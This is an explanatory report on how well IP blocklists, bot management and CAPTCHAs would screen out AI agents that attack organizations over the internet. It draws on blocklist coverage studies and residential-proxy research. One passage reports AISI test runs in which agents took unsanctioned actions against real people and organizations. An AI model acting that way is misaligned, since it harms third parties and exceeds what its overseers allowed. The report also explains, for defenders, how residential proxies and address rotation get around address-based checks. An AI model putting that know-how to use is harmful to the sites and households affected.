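# IP reputation, bot management and CAPTCHAs as defenses against automated AI agents

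## What are these defenses, and when does an attacker meet them?

IP reputation, bot management and CAPTCHAs are methods that websites and networks use to keep out automated visitors. IP reputation is a judgment about an internet address, based on its owner, type and past behavior. Bot management is a service that inspects each request to a site for signs of automation and decides whether to allow, challenge or block it. A CAPTCHA is a test designed to be easy for people and hard for software. Site owners adopted these methods to combat content scraping, spam, ticket scalping and credential stuffing, in which a program tries thousands of stolen passwords on a login page.

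*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) cites industry figures that attribute 30 to 50 percent of all web traffic to bots, and about 14 percent to malicious or unwanted ones. Some bots now run on language models, and some language models can carry out large parts of a cyberattack. An AI agent that attacks an organization over the internet may therefore encounter defenses designed for scrapers and spammers. It may also not encounter them at all, depending on where its traffic comes from and which service it tries to reach.

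### What an address reveals

Every internet connection carries the IP address of the machine that opened it, so that replies can get back. Each address belongs to an autonomous system, a block of the internet run by one operator, such as a cloud company, a home internet provider or a university, and identified by a number called an ASN. Cloudflare's *What is an autonomous system?* reports that over 90,000 ASNs are in use. A central body, IANA, allocates the numbers to five regional registries, which pass them on to network operators and run public lookup services. Anyone who receives a connection can use these services to find out which operator controls the address. The lookup usually identifies only the operator, such as a cloud company, and not the customer who rented the server.

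Commercial databases also list an address's type alongside its operator's name. MaxMind (2025), a company that sells such data, sorts addresses into fifteen types, including hosting, residential, cellular, business and college. A datacenter address (or hosting address) belongs to a cloud or hosting company. Few people browse the web from a rented server, so the address alone makes a login attempt look odd. A residential address belongs to a home internet provider and typically serves one household for a while. Mobile addresses change users much more often. MaxMind scores addresses from 0 to 99.99, with higher scores for those that change users less often. In its *User context data*, many cellular addresses score below 1, while home broadband typically scores above 30.

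These differences affect how many human visitors a site loses when it blocks an address. Blocking a datacenter address turns away few. Blocking a mobile address may turn away many, because internet providers ran short of addresses and can put hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind one, as Giotsas and Fayed of Cloudflare explain in *One IP address, many users*. They compared these shared addresses with others and found almost the same median share of requests that looked automated, 4.8 percent against 4.7. Cloudflare's customers nevertheless throttled the shared addresses three times as often. Much of that burden probably falls on users in Africa and South Asia, where addresses are scarcest.

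Defenders therefore have good reason to treat datacenter traffic harshly and to be careful with traffic from homes and phones. An attacker can exploit that caution with a residential proxy, a service that routes a customer's traffic through home or mobile connections.

### The server in between

Many websites use a reverse proxy, a server that receives every request and passes the ones it accepts to the site's own server (the origin). Cloudflare and Akamai are large companies that run such proxies for other people's sites. According to a count cited by Fayolle and colleagues, 22.7 percent of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026.

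A visitor who looks up the name of a protected site gets the proxy's address and opens an encrypted connection to the proxy. The proxy decrypts the request, so it can inspect it. If the proxy has a stored copy of the page, it returns that; otherwise it fetches the page from the origin over a second connection. Cloudflare's *What is a reverse proxy?* contrasts this arrangement with a forward proxy, which sits in front of the visitors and hides them from the site. Residential proxies are forward proxies, so a single attack may pass through both a forward proxy used by the attacker and a reverse proxy used by the site.

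A company that carries traffic for much of the web can also see that an address has just misbehaved on a thousand other sites, which no single site owner could know.

### One request, from first packet to application

Suppose a program requests the login page of a shop that uses a reverse proxy. The defender learns about the program in stages.

An attacker first meets a check of its IP address, which arrives with the first packet. The defender can look up the address's operator, type and reputation and compare it with a blocklist, a list of addresses or address ranges whose traffic the defender refuses or challenges. A firewall can then drop the connection before the program requests anything. This check takes the least work and uses the least information.

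Then the client and server set up encryption in an exchange called the TLS handshake. The client first sends an unencrypted message listing the encryption methods and options it supports. The contents and their order depend on the client's software, and a method called JA4 condenses them into a short code, the TLS fingerprint. A script that identifies itself as Chrome may still have the fingerprint of a Python library.

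After connecting, the client sends its request with HTTP headers, lines of text that include the name of its software, its preferred language and any cookies. The client can set these headers to any value, so defenders look for mistakes. Akamai's *Detection methods* mentions headers in the wrong order and mismatched browser versions.

So far, the defender has only read what the client sent. To learn more, it has to send JavaScript that runs in the visitor's browser and reads the screen size, fonts, permissions and other attributes, which together make up the browser fingerprint. Most of these attributes become available only after a page has loaded. If the script is part of an ordinary page, the first request has already reached the site by the time the results come in, and an attacker whose exploit fits into one request would be finished.

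A challenge closes this gap because the proxy holds the request until the client responds. The challenge may be a CAPTCHA with a visible puzzle, a non-interactive challenge that scores the browser and session in the background, or a proof-of-work task that makes the client's processor do a calculation. Cloudflare serves 7.6 billion challenges a day. Only a request that gets past all these defenses reaches the application, whose flaws an attacker wants to exploit.

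The order in which information arrives is not quite the order in which a service acts on it. Cloudflare's *Security features interoperability* sets out a fixed sequence for each request:

1. protection against floods of traffic
2. the customer's own rules
3. limits on the request rate
4. ready-made rules against known attack patterns, such as attempts to slip database commands into a form
5. Super Bot Fight Mode, the bot screening in its mid-priced plans

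A block or a challenge at any step ends the sequence. Unlike everything else described here, the ready-made rules in step 4 examine what a request contains rather than who or what sent it. A customer can write an exception in step 2 that lets requests from certain addresses, such as those of its payment processor, skip later steps, including the bot screening.

Customers of Cloudflare's most expensive service get a bot score for each request, from 1 (almost certainly software) to 99, and can use it in their own rules. In one of Cloudflare's examples, a shop blocks requests that score below 30 on its web pages but accepts any score on the paths that its business partners' programs use. The score comes from a machine-learning model that Cloudflare trains on traffic from across its network.

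### What a wrong decision costs

Besides allowing or blocking a request, a defender can challenge it or slow it down. Akamai also offers the option of serving suspected bots different content. These middle options exist because the evidence is often unclear. *Building an Effective Bot Management Strategy* (Sénécal, 2023), by an engineering director at Akamai, describes a "gray area" of requests that are neither clearly human nor clearly automated, and says that skilled attackers shape their traffic to fall within it. Sénécal treats a challenge as a further check that delays a real customer by a few seconds, whereas a block would turn that customer away.

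A false positive is a legitimate visitor, whether a person or a program, that the service treats as a bot. Cloudflare warns that its free bot screening can catch a site's monitoring service or payment processor. The free version allows no exceptions, so the owner must then switch it off or upgrade to a paid plan. In a rarer failure that affected many sites at once on November 18, 2025, a faulty configuration file broke Cloudflare's bot-scoring module, and on the older of its two proxy systems every request received a score of zero. Cloudflare (2025) wrote afterwards that customers who blocked low scores would have turned away large numbers of real visitors, while those who did not use the score in their rules noticed nothing.

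The harm from wrongly letting a bot through varies more than the harm from wrongly blocking a customer. A shop that lets one scraper through loses almost nothing, so it can reasonably set its threshold to block very few customers. But a single request that exploits a flaw in the shop's server may let an attacker take over the server. A threshold that suits bulk abuse can therefore be much too lenient against a patient intruder, and the shop has only one threshold unless somebody writes separate rules for the sensitive pages.

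### Who is asking

Fayolle and colleagues divide automated visitors to websites into three groups, and each tends to fail at a different point.

Plain HTTP scripts use tools such as cURL or wget to fetch the raw text of a page. They are fast and cost almost nothing, but they don't run JavaScript, so any challenge that needs a browser stops them. They can succeed where no such challenge appears. Fayolle and colleagues set up honeysites, which are websites built to record their visitors, and sent cURL to one protected by Cloudflare's free bot screening. cURL got through even though its headers identified it as an automated tool. In the logs, the free mode appeared to block only traffic from known datacenters. The test ran from university addresses, and the researchers believe cURL got through because those addresses had a good reputation.

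Browser automation frameworks such as Selenium, Puppeteer and Playwright let a script control a real browser, so it can run JavaScript, click and fill in forms. But the script handles only what its author foresaw, so an unexpected puzzle usually stops it.

In a web agent, a language model operates the browser. It takes instructions in plain language, reads the page or looks at an image of it, and chooses the next click, so it can at least attempt a challenge that nobody planned for. It also costs more per visit than a script. Some web agents run on their maker's cloud servers. Others run on the user's own machine and use the user's IP address, so they benefit from whatever good reputation that address has.

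A language model with command-line access can attack a site without acting as a web agent. It can write a plain script, start an automation framework or launch a scanner. The site then receives ordinary tool traffic, such as a cURL request, and its defenses block or allow it as they would any other request of that kind.

Many of an attacker's tools do not use HTTP. A port scanner sends packets to find out which services on a machine answer. An SSH client logs in to a remote server's command line, and other programs connect to databases or VPN gateways using those systems' own protocols. This traffic has no HTTP headers for a defender to read and no page on which to put a CAPTCHA, but the defender can still check the IP address and sometimes the TLS fingerprint. The usual reverse proxy does not cover this traffic either. Cloudflare's *Network ports* lists thirteen ports, the numbered channels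 on which a server listens, that its proxy handles by default, all for web traffic. An SSH server behind the same domain name needs either a direct connection to the origin or a separate product. An attacker who learns the origin's IP address can also send web traffic around the proxy, and Cloudflare's *Protect origin IP address* acknowledges that this can happen.

### The stages of an intrusion

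MITRE, an American nonprofit, maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The version released in October 2026 sorts attacks on company networks into fifteen tactics, from reconnaissance to the final damage. Four broader stages are enough to show where an attacker could encounter screening.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Where screening could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Collects names, addresses and software of possible victims, often from public records and search services | Rarely at the victim, who may receive no traffic at all |
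| Scanning | Probes the victim's addresses to see which services answer | Blocklists at the firewall; bot management only where the probe goes to a website behind it |
| Logging in or exploiting | Uses a stolen or guessed password, or sends input that triggers a flaw | Address checks, bot scores and challenges on websites; mostly address checks elsewhere |
| Acting inside | Gains higher privileges, moves between machines, steals or destroys data | Almost nowhere, since the traffic now comes from the victim's own machines |

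Phishing does not fit the table well. MITRE's *Initial Access* lists it as a way into a network, alongside attacks on public-facing servers. But a phishing message arrives by email, and the employee who opens it makes the next connection from inside the network, so screening on the company's website does not affect either step.

Against an attacker who comes in from the internet, these defenses have to work during scanning, login or the exploit. The best-known tests of AI hacking start too late in an attack to show whether an AI agent on a rented cloud server would get far enough to try an exploit. AISI, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. The test networks had no active defenders or defensive tools. By May, a newer version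 of the model had completed both of AISI's simulated networks. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) also used networks that an earlier intruder had already breached, and gave the attacking agent a machine to attack from and a list of target addresses. With nobody defending, the agent took over both networks.

In July 2026, some agents that AISI was testing with live internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, though the most serious attempts failed. Screening should work best against an attacker on a rented server, because the datacenter address is visible from the first packet. An agent that gets through from there would be less likely to be stopped by the same checks on a home connection.

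## How much attack traffic does an IP blocklist catch?

A defender can check a visitor's IP address before anything else, but the check helps only if a blocklist already includes that address. In measurements published since 2023, coverage ranged from about 2 percent of attacking addresses for an average single list to about 70 percent for fifty lists combined. Most of that range comes from which lists the researchers tested and which attackers they counted. Lists work best against machines that scan the whole internet day after day, and worst against addresses that have never attacked before.

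### How a list is built

Most blocklists collect addresses caught misbehaving, and much of the evidence comes from traps. A honeypot is a machine that imitates a real server so that attackers will try to break in. A network telescope is a range of addresses with no services on them, so nobody has a good reason to connect. Spam traps apply the same idea to email. *HADES Attack*, by Li, Lu and colleagues, studied 29 providers of email blocklists and found that they rely heavily on hidden servers of this kind. IPThreat's *Why IP Blocklists Fail Threat Hunters Who Trust Them Too Much* also lists complaints from network operators and traffic from seized botnets (networks of hijacked machines) as sources, and warns that each source has its own delay and error rate.

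The maintainer of a list must then decide how much evidence is enough to include an address. Deri and Fusco (2023), in *Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness*, looked up 500 addresses that had scanned an Italian service provider in AbuseIPDB, a public database of complaints. The database had entries for 98 percent of the addresses, but only 25 percent had a confidence rating of 100 percent. A defender who blocks on any complaint would stop nearly all of these scanners, but would also block addresses reported by mistake.

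Other lists include addresses without evidence of misbehavior. Cloud companies publish the address ranges they own, and a defender can block those ranges in advance. A whole-ASN rule covers every address in an operator's network, so it affects the network's other users as well as bots. In *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), 82.54 percent of bot requests to a honeysite came from networks on public ASN blocklists, while lists of individual addresses covered 15.86 percent.

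Some lists include both single addresses and blocks of addresses. The Emerging Threats list that Deri and Fusco tested had only 1,608 entries but covered 16.4 million addresses, because some entries were blocks of 65,536 addresses each. The Stratosphere list had 14,518 entries, each for a single address.

### How long an entry lasts

An address used in an attack may pass to a harmless website within days, so maintainers have to delete old entries. They do so at very different speeds. Among the lists that Deri and Fusco followed, the share of entries that changed from one day to the next ranged from 1 percent to 36 percent. Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues tracked 151 public lists in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (2020). According to APNIC's summary of their results, *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020), 42 percent of all listed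 addresses came off within two days, compared with 77 percent of those that internet providers reassign frequently.

Removing an address from a blocklist quickly protects its next user, but it also lets attackers return. *Can Public IP Blocklists Explain Internet Radiation?* (Cossaro, Ravalico et al., 2025) followed 1,182 very active scanners that were already on a list when they first appeared. The lists later dropped 1,087 of them, and 605 of those eventually reappeared.

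A blocklist goes out of date faster when attackers change addresses more often. Deri and Fusco reused one day's list for four more days, and its match rate ended only 1.4 percentage points below that of a fresh list. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) found faster decay when a censor tries to block the short-lived proxies that volunteers run to help people get around censorship. A list that was not updated covered about 80 percent of the next day's proxies and 65 percent after a week. A blocklist probably decays more like this against attackers who change addresses frequently.

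### Why the measurements disagree

Deri and Fusco monitored the Italian provider, which hosts about 5,000 servers, and a northern European university with over 100,000 addresses. They counted an outside address as a scanner if it contacted at least 128 unused addresses in a day, leaving out web traffic to avoid counting crawlers. The best of six free lists, Stratosphere's, included only 50.5 percent of the scanners that contacted the provider and 14.6 percent of those that contacted the university, though these should have been easy to catch. Adding two more lists raised the figures to 50.9 and 14.7 percent. Three of the six lists matched almost nothing, though one of those tracks only certain kinds of malware.

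Coverage varied between machines too. On one day at a Dutch hosting company, the lists included 73 percent of the 75 attackers on a web server but 42 percent of the 450 attackers on a mail server. Deri and Fusco also checked for false positives and found that none of the visitors whose traffic showed no problems or only minor ones were on the lists. They concluded that the lists' maintainers would rather miss attackers than block innocent visitors.

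Cossaro and colleagues got much higher coverage by combining 50 lists. Between July and September 2024, they recorded about 253,000 scanning addresses at four network telescopes in Europe and South America, and 71 percent of these appeared on at least one list at some point. Four lists supplied most of the coverage, and the broadest, MalwareWorld, included 67 percent of the addresses alone. But most entries on the broad lists never appeared at the telescopes. The combined lists also included 27 percent of 12,725 addresses known to belong to harmless scanners, such as research projects.

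Slow listing was a bigger problem than the overall figure suggests. Cossaro and colleagues examined the 2,509 busiest sources separately. On the day they first appeared, 53 percent were on no list, and 40 percent never got onto one. For sources that started unlisted and were added later, the median delay was four days. Among sources that were ever listed, the median was active for only four days, so a list could easily add a source just as its scanning was ending.

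GreyNoise, a company that runs internet sensors and sells the resulting data, reported the lowest coverage. GreyNoise (2026) compared the 119,842 malicious addresses its sensors recorded on May 14, 2026, with eleven widely used lists. On average, a list contained 2.0 percent of those addresses. The best list contained 4.3 percent, and a list with half a million entries contained 1.85 percent.

GreyNoise sells a competing blocklist, so it had an interest in this result. Its method also made low figures likely, because it tested each list separately and most lists were small. A list of 15,000 single addresses could match at most 12.5 percent of 119,842 attackers, even if every entry were correct. One list of that size, CINS Army, matched 2.97 percent of GreyNoise's addresses but about 20 percent of the addresses in the telescope study.

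The two groups also counted different attackers. Cossaro and colleagues discarded sources that sent only a few packets, mainly to exclude replies from victims of other attacks. This removed about 95 percent of addresses but only 12 percent of traffic. It would also have removed a quiet attacker who probed a handful of machines, so the 71 percent figure is best read as coverage of noisy scanners.

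### More than half of the worst attempts came from new addresses

The largest recent dataset comes from GreyNoise's *2026 State of the Edge Report*, which covers attacks on edge devices (the VPN gateways, firewalls and routers that face the public internet) and other exposed systems. From July 23 to December 31, 2025, sensors in more than 80 countries recorded 2.97 billion malicious sessions from 3.8 million IP addresses, or about 212 a second. GreyNoise excluded known harmless scanners and traffic whose source address the sender could have forged.

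Much of this traffic was routine. SSH, the remote command-line service, received more than 639 million sessions. Palo Alto Networks' VPN products received 16.7 million, Cisco's 3.0 million and Fortinet's 1.6 million. Flaws disclosed before 2015 received 7.3 million sessions, four times as many as flaws disclosed in 2023 and 2024.

GreyNoise had no earlier record of the addresses behind 52 percent of attempts at remote code execution, in which an attacker exploits a flaw to run commands on someone else's machine. According to Help Net Security's *Edge systems take the brunt of internet-wide exploitation attempts* (2026), attempts to inject database commands or bypass a login showed a similar pattern, while low-severity reconnaissance came more often from known addresses. So a list that blocks most scanning may still miss much of the exploitation that follows. This may be because attackers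 save fresh addresses for the attempts they care about.

GreyNoise's report page makes the stronger claim that these addresses were too new to be in any threat feed. The 52 percent figure doesn't establish this, because it is based only on GreyNoise's own records, and another company might have seen some of the addresses earlier. The figure also counts attempts rather than addresses, so a few busy new addresses could account for much of it. Still, GreyNoise has one of the largest sensor networks, so an organization that relies on a few free lists would probably recognize fewer of the attackers.

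The report also describes a campaign that tried stolen or guessed passwords on Remote Desktop services in the United States. It grew from 2,000 to 300,000 addresses in 72 days. GreyNoise classified 73 percent of them as residential, largely in Brazil and Argentina, and had no earlier record of them. With the attempts spread across so many addresses, each address could make only a few and attract little notice.

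### What a sensor can and cannot show

A sensor provides direct evidence that an address sent an attack, but it cannot show whether the same attack worked on a real organization, who rented the server, or whether a person or an AI agent gave the commands.

It also records only attackers who happen to reach it. *OllamaDrama* (2026) ran four honeypots that imitated servers for language models, and 65 percent of the visiting addresses contacted only one of the four. GreyNoise has more than 5,000 sensors, but the internet has about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses (IPv4 is the older and still very common address format). If each sensor has one address and an attacker picks *n* targets at random, the chance of hitting at least one sensor is

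1 − (1 − 5,000 / 4,300,000,000)ⁿ

An attacker who picks targets at random has about a 69 percent chance of reaching at least one sensor with a million targets, and about a 0.1 percent chance with a thousand. An attacker who finds one company's VPN gateway through a public search service and connects only to that gateway will not reach a sensor. GreyNoise's 52 percent therefore describes attackers who try many targets. The share with no record is probably higher among attackers who choose their victims individually.

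Forged source addresses cause the opposite problem, because they can fill a list with machines that did nothing. GreyNoise's *Ghost Fleet* describes a week in March 2026 when 242,666 new addresses registered in Hong Kong appeared in its data. Only 702 completed the exchange that opens a connection, which proves that a sender can receive replies at its address. A list that added the source address of every packet would have gained almost a quarter of a million unverified entries.

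### Blocking a whole network

If individual addresses change too quickly to block, a defender can block the networks they come from. In GreyNoise's data, one hosting provider, UCLOUD, accounted for 392 million sessions, about 13 percent of the total (GreyNoise gives 14). Amazon's cloud accounted for 80 million and Microsoft's for 59 million. The top five autonomous systems together produced roughly 30 percent of sessions. A company with no customers or partners on those networks could block about that share of its attack traffic with five rules, if its traffic resembled what GreyNoise's sensors recorded.

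A blocklist can remove much of the attack traffic and still leave a server at risk. In late 2025, attackers exploited React2Shell, a remote-code-execution flaw in a widely used web framework. GreyNoise recorded 5.93 million sessions targeting the flaw, 44.5 percent of them from one hosting provider, MEVSPACE. Blocking MEVSPACE would have left more than three million sessions, and one successful attempt is enough to compromise a vulnerable server.

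The networks that send the most traffic also change. In the same week of March 2026, UCLOUD's traffic rose from 9.7 million sessions to 55.4 million, while another network that had sent 10.7 million sessions the week before disappeared from GreyNoise's data. A defender who writes ASN rules by hand would have to keep revising them. Only 2 of 94 security vendors flagged one of the heaviest sources, an address at MEVSPACE that sent almost 8 million sessions a week, so ordinary reputation services were little help against it.

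A broader option is to block all hosting companies. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, sells a web firewall with a ready-made rule for this. According to AWS's *IP reputation rule groups*, the rule omits AWS's own addresses, so a site that depends on it would still accept requests from servers rented from AWS, the largest cloud company.

The people and programs that such a rule turns away include:

- **Office workers.** Some companies send their employees' browsing through a datacenter. Justin H. (2024), in *AWS WAF list*, wrote on a mailing list for network operators that his hosting company's business customers had lost access to various websites because of the AWS rule. Reddit and Eventbrite, which used it, refused to make exceptions.
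- **Partners' software.** Haruta, in *Got a false positive! AWS WAF HostingProviderIPList may block system linking*, describes how the rule blocked a legitimate connection between two companies' systems. Payment processors and services that monitor whether a site is online also run on rented servers, so they face the same risk.
- **VPN users.** A commercial VPN typically sends its customers' traffic out through a datacenter. AWS itself cautions that addresses of this kind are very common among legitimate users and businesses, and suggests that site owners label such requests and then limit their rate or challenge them.

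A large shop that blocked every cloud address could lose a noticeable share of its human visitors. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) analyzed requests to one of the largest content delivery networks, which store copies of websites on servers near their visitors. Cloud networks supplied 12 percent of the IPv4 traffic from addresses that many people use at once, mostly through proxy services. This traffic from cloud networks made up about 5 percent of all IPv4 requests in the data.

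An organization's VPN gateway is different because its legitimate users are employees, who mostly connect from homes, hotels and phones. If no partner or remote office connects from a rented server, blocking cloud IP ranges at the gateway shuts out few legitimate users and takes away the cheapest place to attack from.

### Many people behind one address

Blocking a single address can also hurt bystanders if an internet provider has put many subscribers behind it, a practice called carrier-grade NAT. Most of these subscribers don't know that they share an address. If one subscriber's infected laptop gets the address onto a blocklist, the others lose access too.

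Hsu and colleagues measured how common this is from the daily rhythm of traffic. One household's requests come in irregular bursts, but the combined requests of many households form a smooth curve that rises and falls every 24 hours. In tests on networks in several countries, this curve emerged once the researchers had combined the traffic of between 45 and 160 subscribers, so they estimate that an address with such a curve generally serves at least 50 to 100 subscribers.

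In July 2025, only 1.6 percent of active IPv4 addresses fitted the pattern, but they sent 41.1 percent of all IPv4 requests. On average, mistakenly blocking one of these addresses turns away about 43 times as much traffic as mistakenly blocking another address. Shared addresses carried 29 percent of IPv4 traffic in Europe and 32 percent in North America, but more than half in Africa and Asia, and 97 percent in Somalia.

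Blocking an address that many users share through carrier-grade NAT also stops relatively few bots. Giotsas and Fayed found that bots made an average of 7 percent of the requests from these addresses, compared with 13.1 percent from other addresses. The figure was below 15 percent for most of the shared addresses. A site that blocks one of them will usually turn away at least five human requests for every automated one.

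Ramanathan and colleagues tried to count the bystanders directly. They searched BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, for addresses with several users active at once, and checked those addresses against the 151 blocklists. About 60 percent of the lists contained at least one such address. They found up to 78 users behind a single listed address, and some addresses stayed listed for 44 days. Both figures are probably too low, because the search covered only BitTorrent users and the longer of the two measurement periods lasted exactly 44 days. In 68 percent of cases, however, they found only two users.

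The researchers also surveyed 65 network operators and found that many used blocklists to drop traffic outright. They proposed a separate "greylist" of shared and frequently reassigned addresses, which operators could treat more leniently. This would reduce the harm to legitimate users but also make it easier for attackers on the same addresses to get through.

### A server rented an hour ago

Suppose an attacker rents a cloud server at 9:00. At 9:20, the server probes 300 addresses for a VPN gateway with a known flaw. At 9:50, it sends an exploit to one of them.

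| Kind of list on the gateway's firewall | Would it stop the exploit? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses seen attacking, updated daily | No | The new server has no record yet |
| Addresses seen attacking, updated hourly | Very unlikely | A probe would have to hit a sensor, and the new entry would have to reach the firewall within half an hour |
| Addresses with complaints | No | Somebody would first have to notice the probes and report them |
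| Spam-trap list | No | The server has sent no email |
| Published cloud ranges | Yes, if the list includes this provider | The provider owned the address before the attacker rented it |
| Whole-ASN rule | Yes, if the defender already blocks this operator | The rule covers every address in the network |

An attacker that probes 300 random targets has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of hitting any of 5,000 sensors. Even if it hits one, its address might reach the blocklist too late, because GreyNoise refreshes its blocklists once an hour.

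Even a daily list would stop the exploit if the server's previous customer had scanned the internet from the same address and the entry had not yet expired. The list would be blocking the attacker by mistake, since the entry concerned the previous customer, and it would have blocked an innocent company that rented the server at 9:00 for the same reason.

A list of past attackers is more useful if an attacker keeps using the same server. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* (2026) describes an AI-run campaign on August 31, 2026 against PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. The attacker used an IP address that GreyNoise had been tracking since early July for attacks on other products. Any organization blocking GreyNoise's known attackers could have refused the connection without blocking the hosting company's other customers.

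## What do residential proxies change?

A rule that blocks cloud addresses would stop an attacker who connects to the target directly from a newly rented server. With a residential proxy, the attacker's program still runs on that server, but its traffic reaches the target from a home address. Some AI browser agents that run in the cloud already reach websites this way. The defender can't block that address without also blocking the people who live there.

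A customer of a proxy service connects to the service's gateway server, which passes each request to an exit node, such as a home TV box. The exit node opens its own connection to the target and sends the response back. Customers can often choose the exit node's country or even city. Lumen, a network operator that tracks proxy services, found the working files of a card fraudster in Vietnam. The fraudster discarded proxies that a commercial fraud-scoring service already rated as risky and preferred exit nodes in the US state where the fraud would take place. Attackers can therefore use reputation data to find addresses with a clean record.

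*Resident Evil* (Mi, Feng and colleagues, 2019) was the first large study of residential proxy services. Between June and November 2017, the researchers subscribed to five services and sent 62 million requests through the proxies to their own web servers. Each request went to a unique web address, so they could match it to the service that carried it and record the exit node's IP address. For $2,800, they collected 6.18 million IP addresses in 238 countries and regions. Their classifier labeled 95.22 percent of these as residential.

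Public blocklists and threat feeds included only 2.20 percent of the residential proxy addresses. Many of the others may never have been used in an attack, but an attacker who rents one still benefits from its clean record.

### Where the exit nodes come from

A residential proxy service needs software running on devices in other people's homes. Large services often get it there through software kits that developers build into their apps. Google identified more than 600 Android apps containing kits from one network, IPIDEA, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, reports that the proxy-tracking company Spur found proxy kits in 42 percent of the apps available for LG's smart TVs and in more than a quarter of those for Samsung's.

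Other devices come with the software already installed. Cheap Android TV boxes are a major source of these devices, and sellers often advertise them as a way to watch subscription channels for free. KrebsOnSecurity's *The Kimwolf Botnet is Stalking Your Local Network* (2026) describes boxes costing $40 to $400 that either come with malware or need an unofficial app store that installs it. These boxes also put the owner's other devices at risk. Kimwolf's operators used proxy services to get past the routers that normally shield home networks, and infected more than 2 million devices.

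Smaller services tend to use infected routers, especially old models that no longer receive security updates. Lumen compares their operators to estate agents because they charge for an address's quality and location, whereas large services compete on volume and price. Router-based proxies can still be cheap, though. In December 2025, the service SocksEscort was selling 5,000 proxies for $200 a month, or 4 cents each, according to The Hacker News.

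Some people knowingly join residential proxy networks through apps that pay them for "unused bandwidth", but they may not know who will use the connection. Silent Push's *How Peer2Profit and Astroproxy Turn Your Bandwidth Into Someone Else's Product* describes how the company's researchers enrolled their own device with Peer2Profit and then saw the device's address on sale at Astroproxy. The person who agrees also may not have the authority to share the network. For example, a phone running such an app turns a café's Wi-Fi into an exit node as soon as it connects.

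Proxy companies usually say that device owners have consented to the use of their devices. Mi and colleagues found that none of the five services they studied relied entirely on consent. They identified 237,029 exit nodes as devices such as routers and cameras, many of them probably hijacked. They also found 67 programs that acted as exit nodes, and antivirus tools flagged 50 of these programs as malicious.

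### Rotation and resale

The gateway assigns each request to an exit node. Mi and colleagues describe three types of gateway. A non-sticky gateway switches to another exit node after every request. A sticky gateway keeps the same exit node for a set time, typically between one and ten minutes in their tests, or until the device goes offline. A half-sticky gateway lets the customer switch between sticky and non-sticky modes.

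Rotating through addresses defeats limits that count requests per address. Suppose a site allows five failed logins per address per hour. An attacker with 10,000 exit nodes can try 10,000 passwords and use each address only once, so the limit never takes effect. Blocking the addresses afterwards does little good, because the attacker has moved on and the block now affects the households that still use those addresses.

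Services also sell one another's exit nodes. Mi and colleagues found that IAPS Security was reselling access to Luminati, a larger service. IAPS ran no background checks and accepted bitcoin, so a customer Luminati might have questioned could reach Luminati's network through IAPS. Two of the other services shared the same infrastructure.

Resale has since become normal in the industry. Lumen found that most large services build their own botnets and then add other companies' devices, which is how a service with 500,000 devices can offer five million. IPinfo, which sells IP address data, monitors more than 110 proxy services and found in *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* that 46 percent of all residential proxy addresses appeared in more than one service's pool. Adding up services' advertised sizes would therefore count many devices more than once.

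### What GreyNoise's sensors recorded

GreyNoise (2026) published the largest recent comparison of attacks from homes and datacenters. Between November 29, 2025, and February 27, 2026, its sensors recorded 4.02 billion malicious sessions from 5.72 million addresses. Home connections accounted for 39 percent of the addresses but only 22 percent of the sessions. Help Net Security's *Residential proxies make a mockery of IP-based defenses* reports that these connections were spread over 683 internet providers, none of which contributed more than 8 percent of the residential traffic. Blocking a few whole ASNs would therefore accomplish little, even if a defender were willing to block home providers.

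Some of these "home" addresses did not belong to homes. Censys, a company that scans the internet to identify devices, checked a sample for GreyNoise. GreyNoise's *The Invisible Army* reports that 42 percent were residential, or 62 percent counting compromised home equipment such as routers. The other 38 percent were misclassified servers or scanners. If the sample was representative, homes made up about 24 percent of all attacking addresses rather than 39 percent.

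GreyNoise also reports that 78 percent of the residential addresses appeared at most twice across its entire sensor network, and concludes that they rotate too quickly for any reputation feed to track. This is hard to accept as it stands, because GreyNoise gives an average of fewer than three sessions per residential address, while its totals imply about 396 (22 percent of 4.02 billion sessions divided among 39 percent of 5.72 million addresses).

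The low average probably comes from a sample of 30,000 sessions that GreyNoise used to classify addresses. If the 78 percent figure came from the same sample, and the sample was random, the figure is weak evidence of rotation. An address with 396 sessions in the full data would have had only about a 0.3 percent chance of appearing in the sample, so almost any address would have looked short-lived.

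Better evidence of rotation comes from inside a proxy network. Layer3 Intel, a company that tracks proxy services, reports in *Measuring the NetNut takedown* that it sent about 2 million requests an hour through NetNut and saw them leave from about 1.2 million different addresses.

#### Exploits came mostly from elsewhere

Only 0.1 percent of residential sessions carried an exploit. From hosting networks, the share was 1.0 percent. Because hosting networks also sent far more traffic, the gap in absolute numbers is wider still. For every million sessions:

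| Source | Sessions | Share with an exploit | Sessions with an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential | 220,000 | 0.1% | 220 |
| Everything else, if all of it were hosting | 780,000 | 1.0% | 7,800 |

On these assumptions, about 35 exploit sessions came from datacenters for each one from a home. The datacenter figure of 7,800 is an upper bound, because some of the non-residential sessions must have come from businesses, universities or mobile networks. Servers misclassified as residential matter less here, since moving all 220 residential exploit sessions to the datacenter total would raise it by less than 3 percent.

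The residential rate may also be imprecise. If GreyNoise calculated it from the 30,000-session sample, it is based on only about seven exploit sessions, and the true rate could easily be half or double the reported one. Even if it were double, datacenters could still account for nearly 18 times as many exploit sessions as homes.

GreyNoise attributes the difference to attackers scanning through home connections and then sending exploits from rented servers. The figures fit that explanation, but they don't connect particular scans with particular exploits, and much of the residential traffic may have had nothing to do with rented proxies. Some of it came from worms that spread through Windows file sharing, which scan for more PCs to infect, not for targets to attack from a datacenter. Residential addresses accounted for 84 percent of the worm traffic. In India, residential traffic fell by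 34 percent at night, probably because people switched off their infected PCs.

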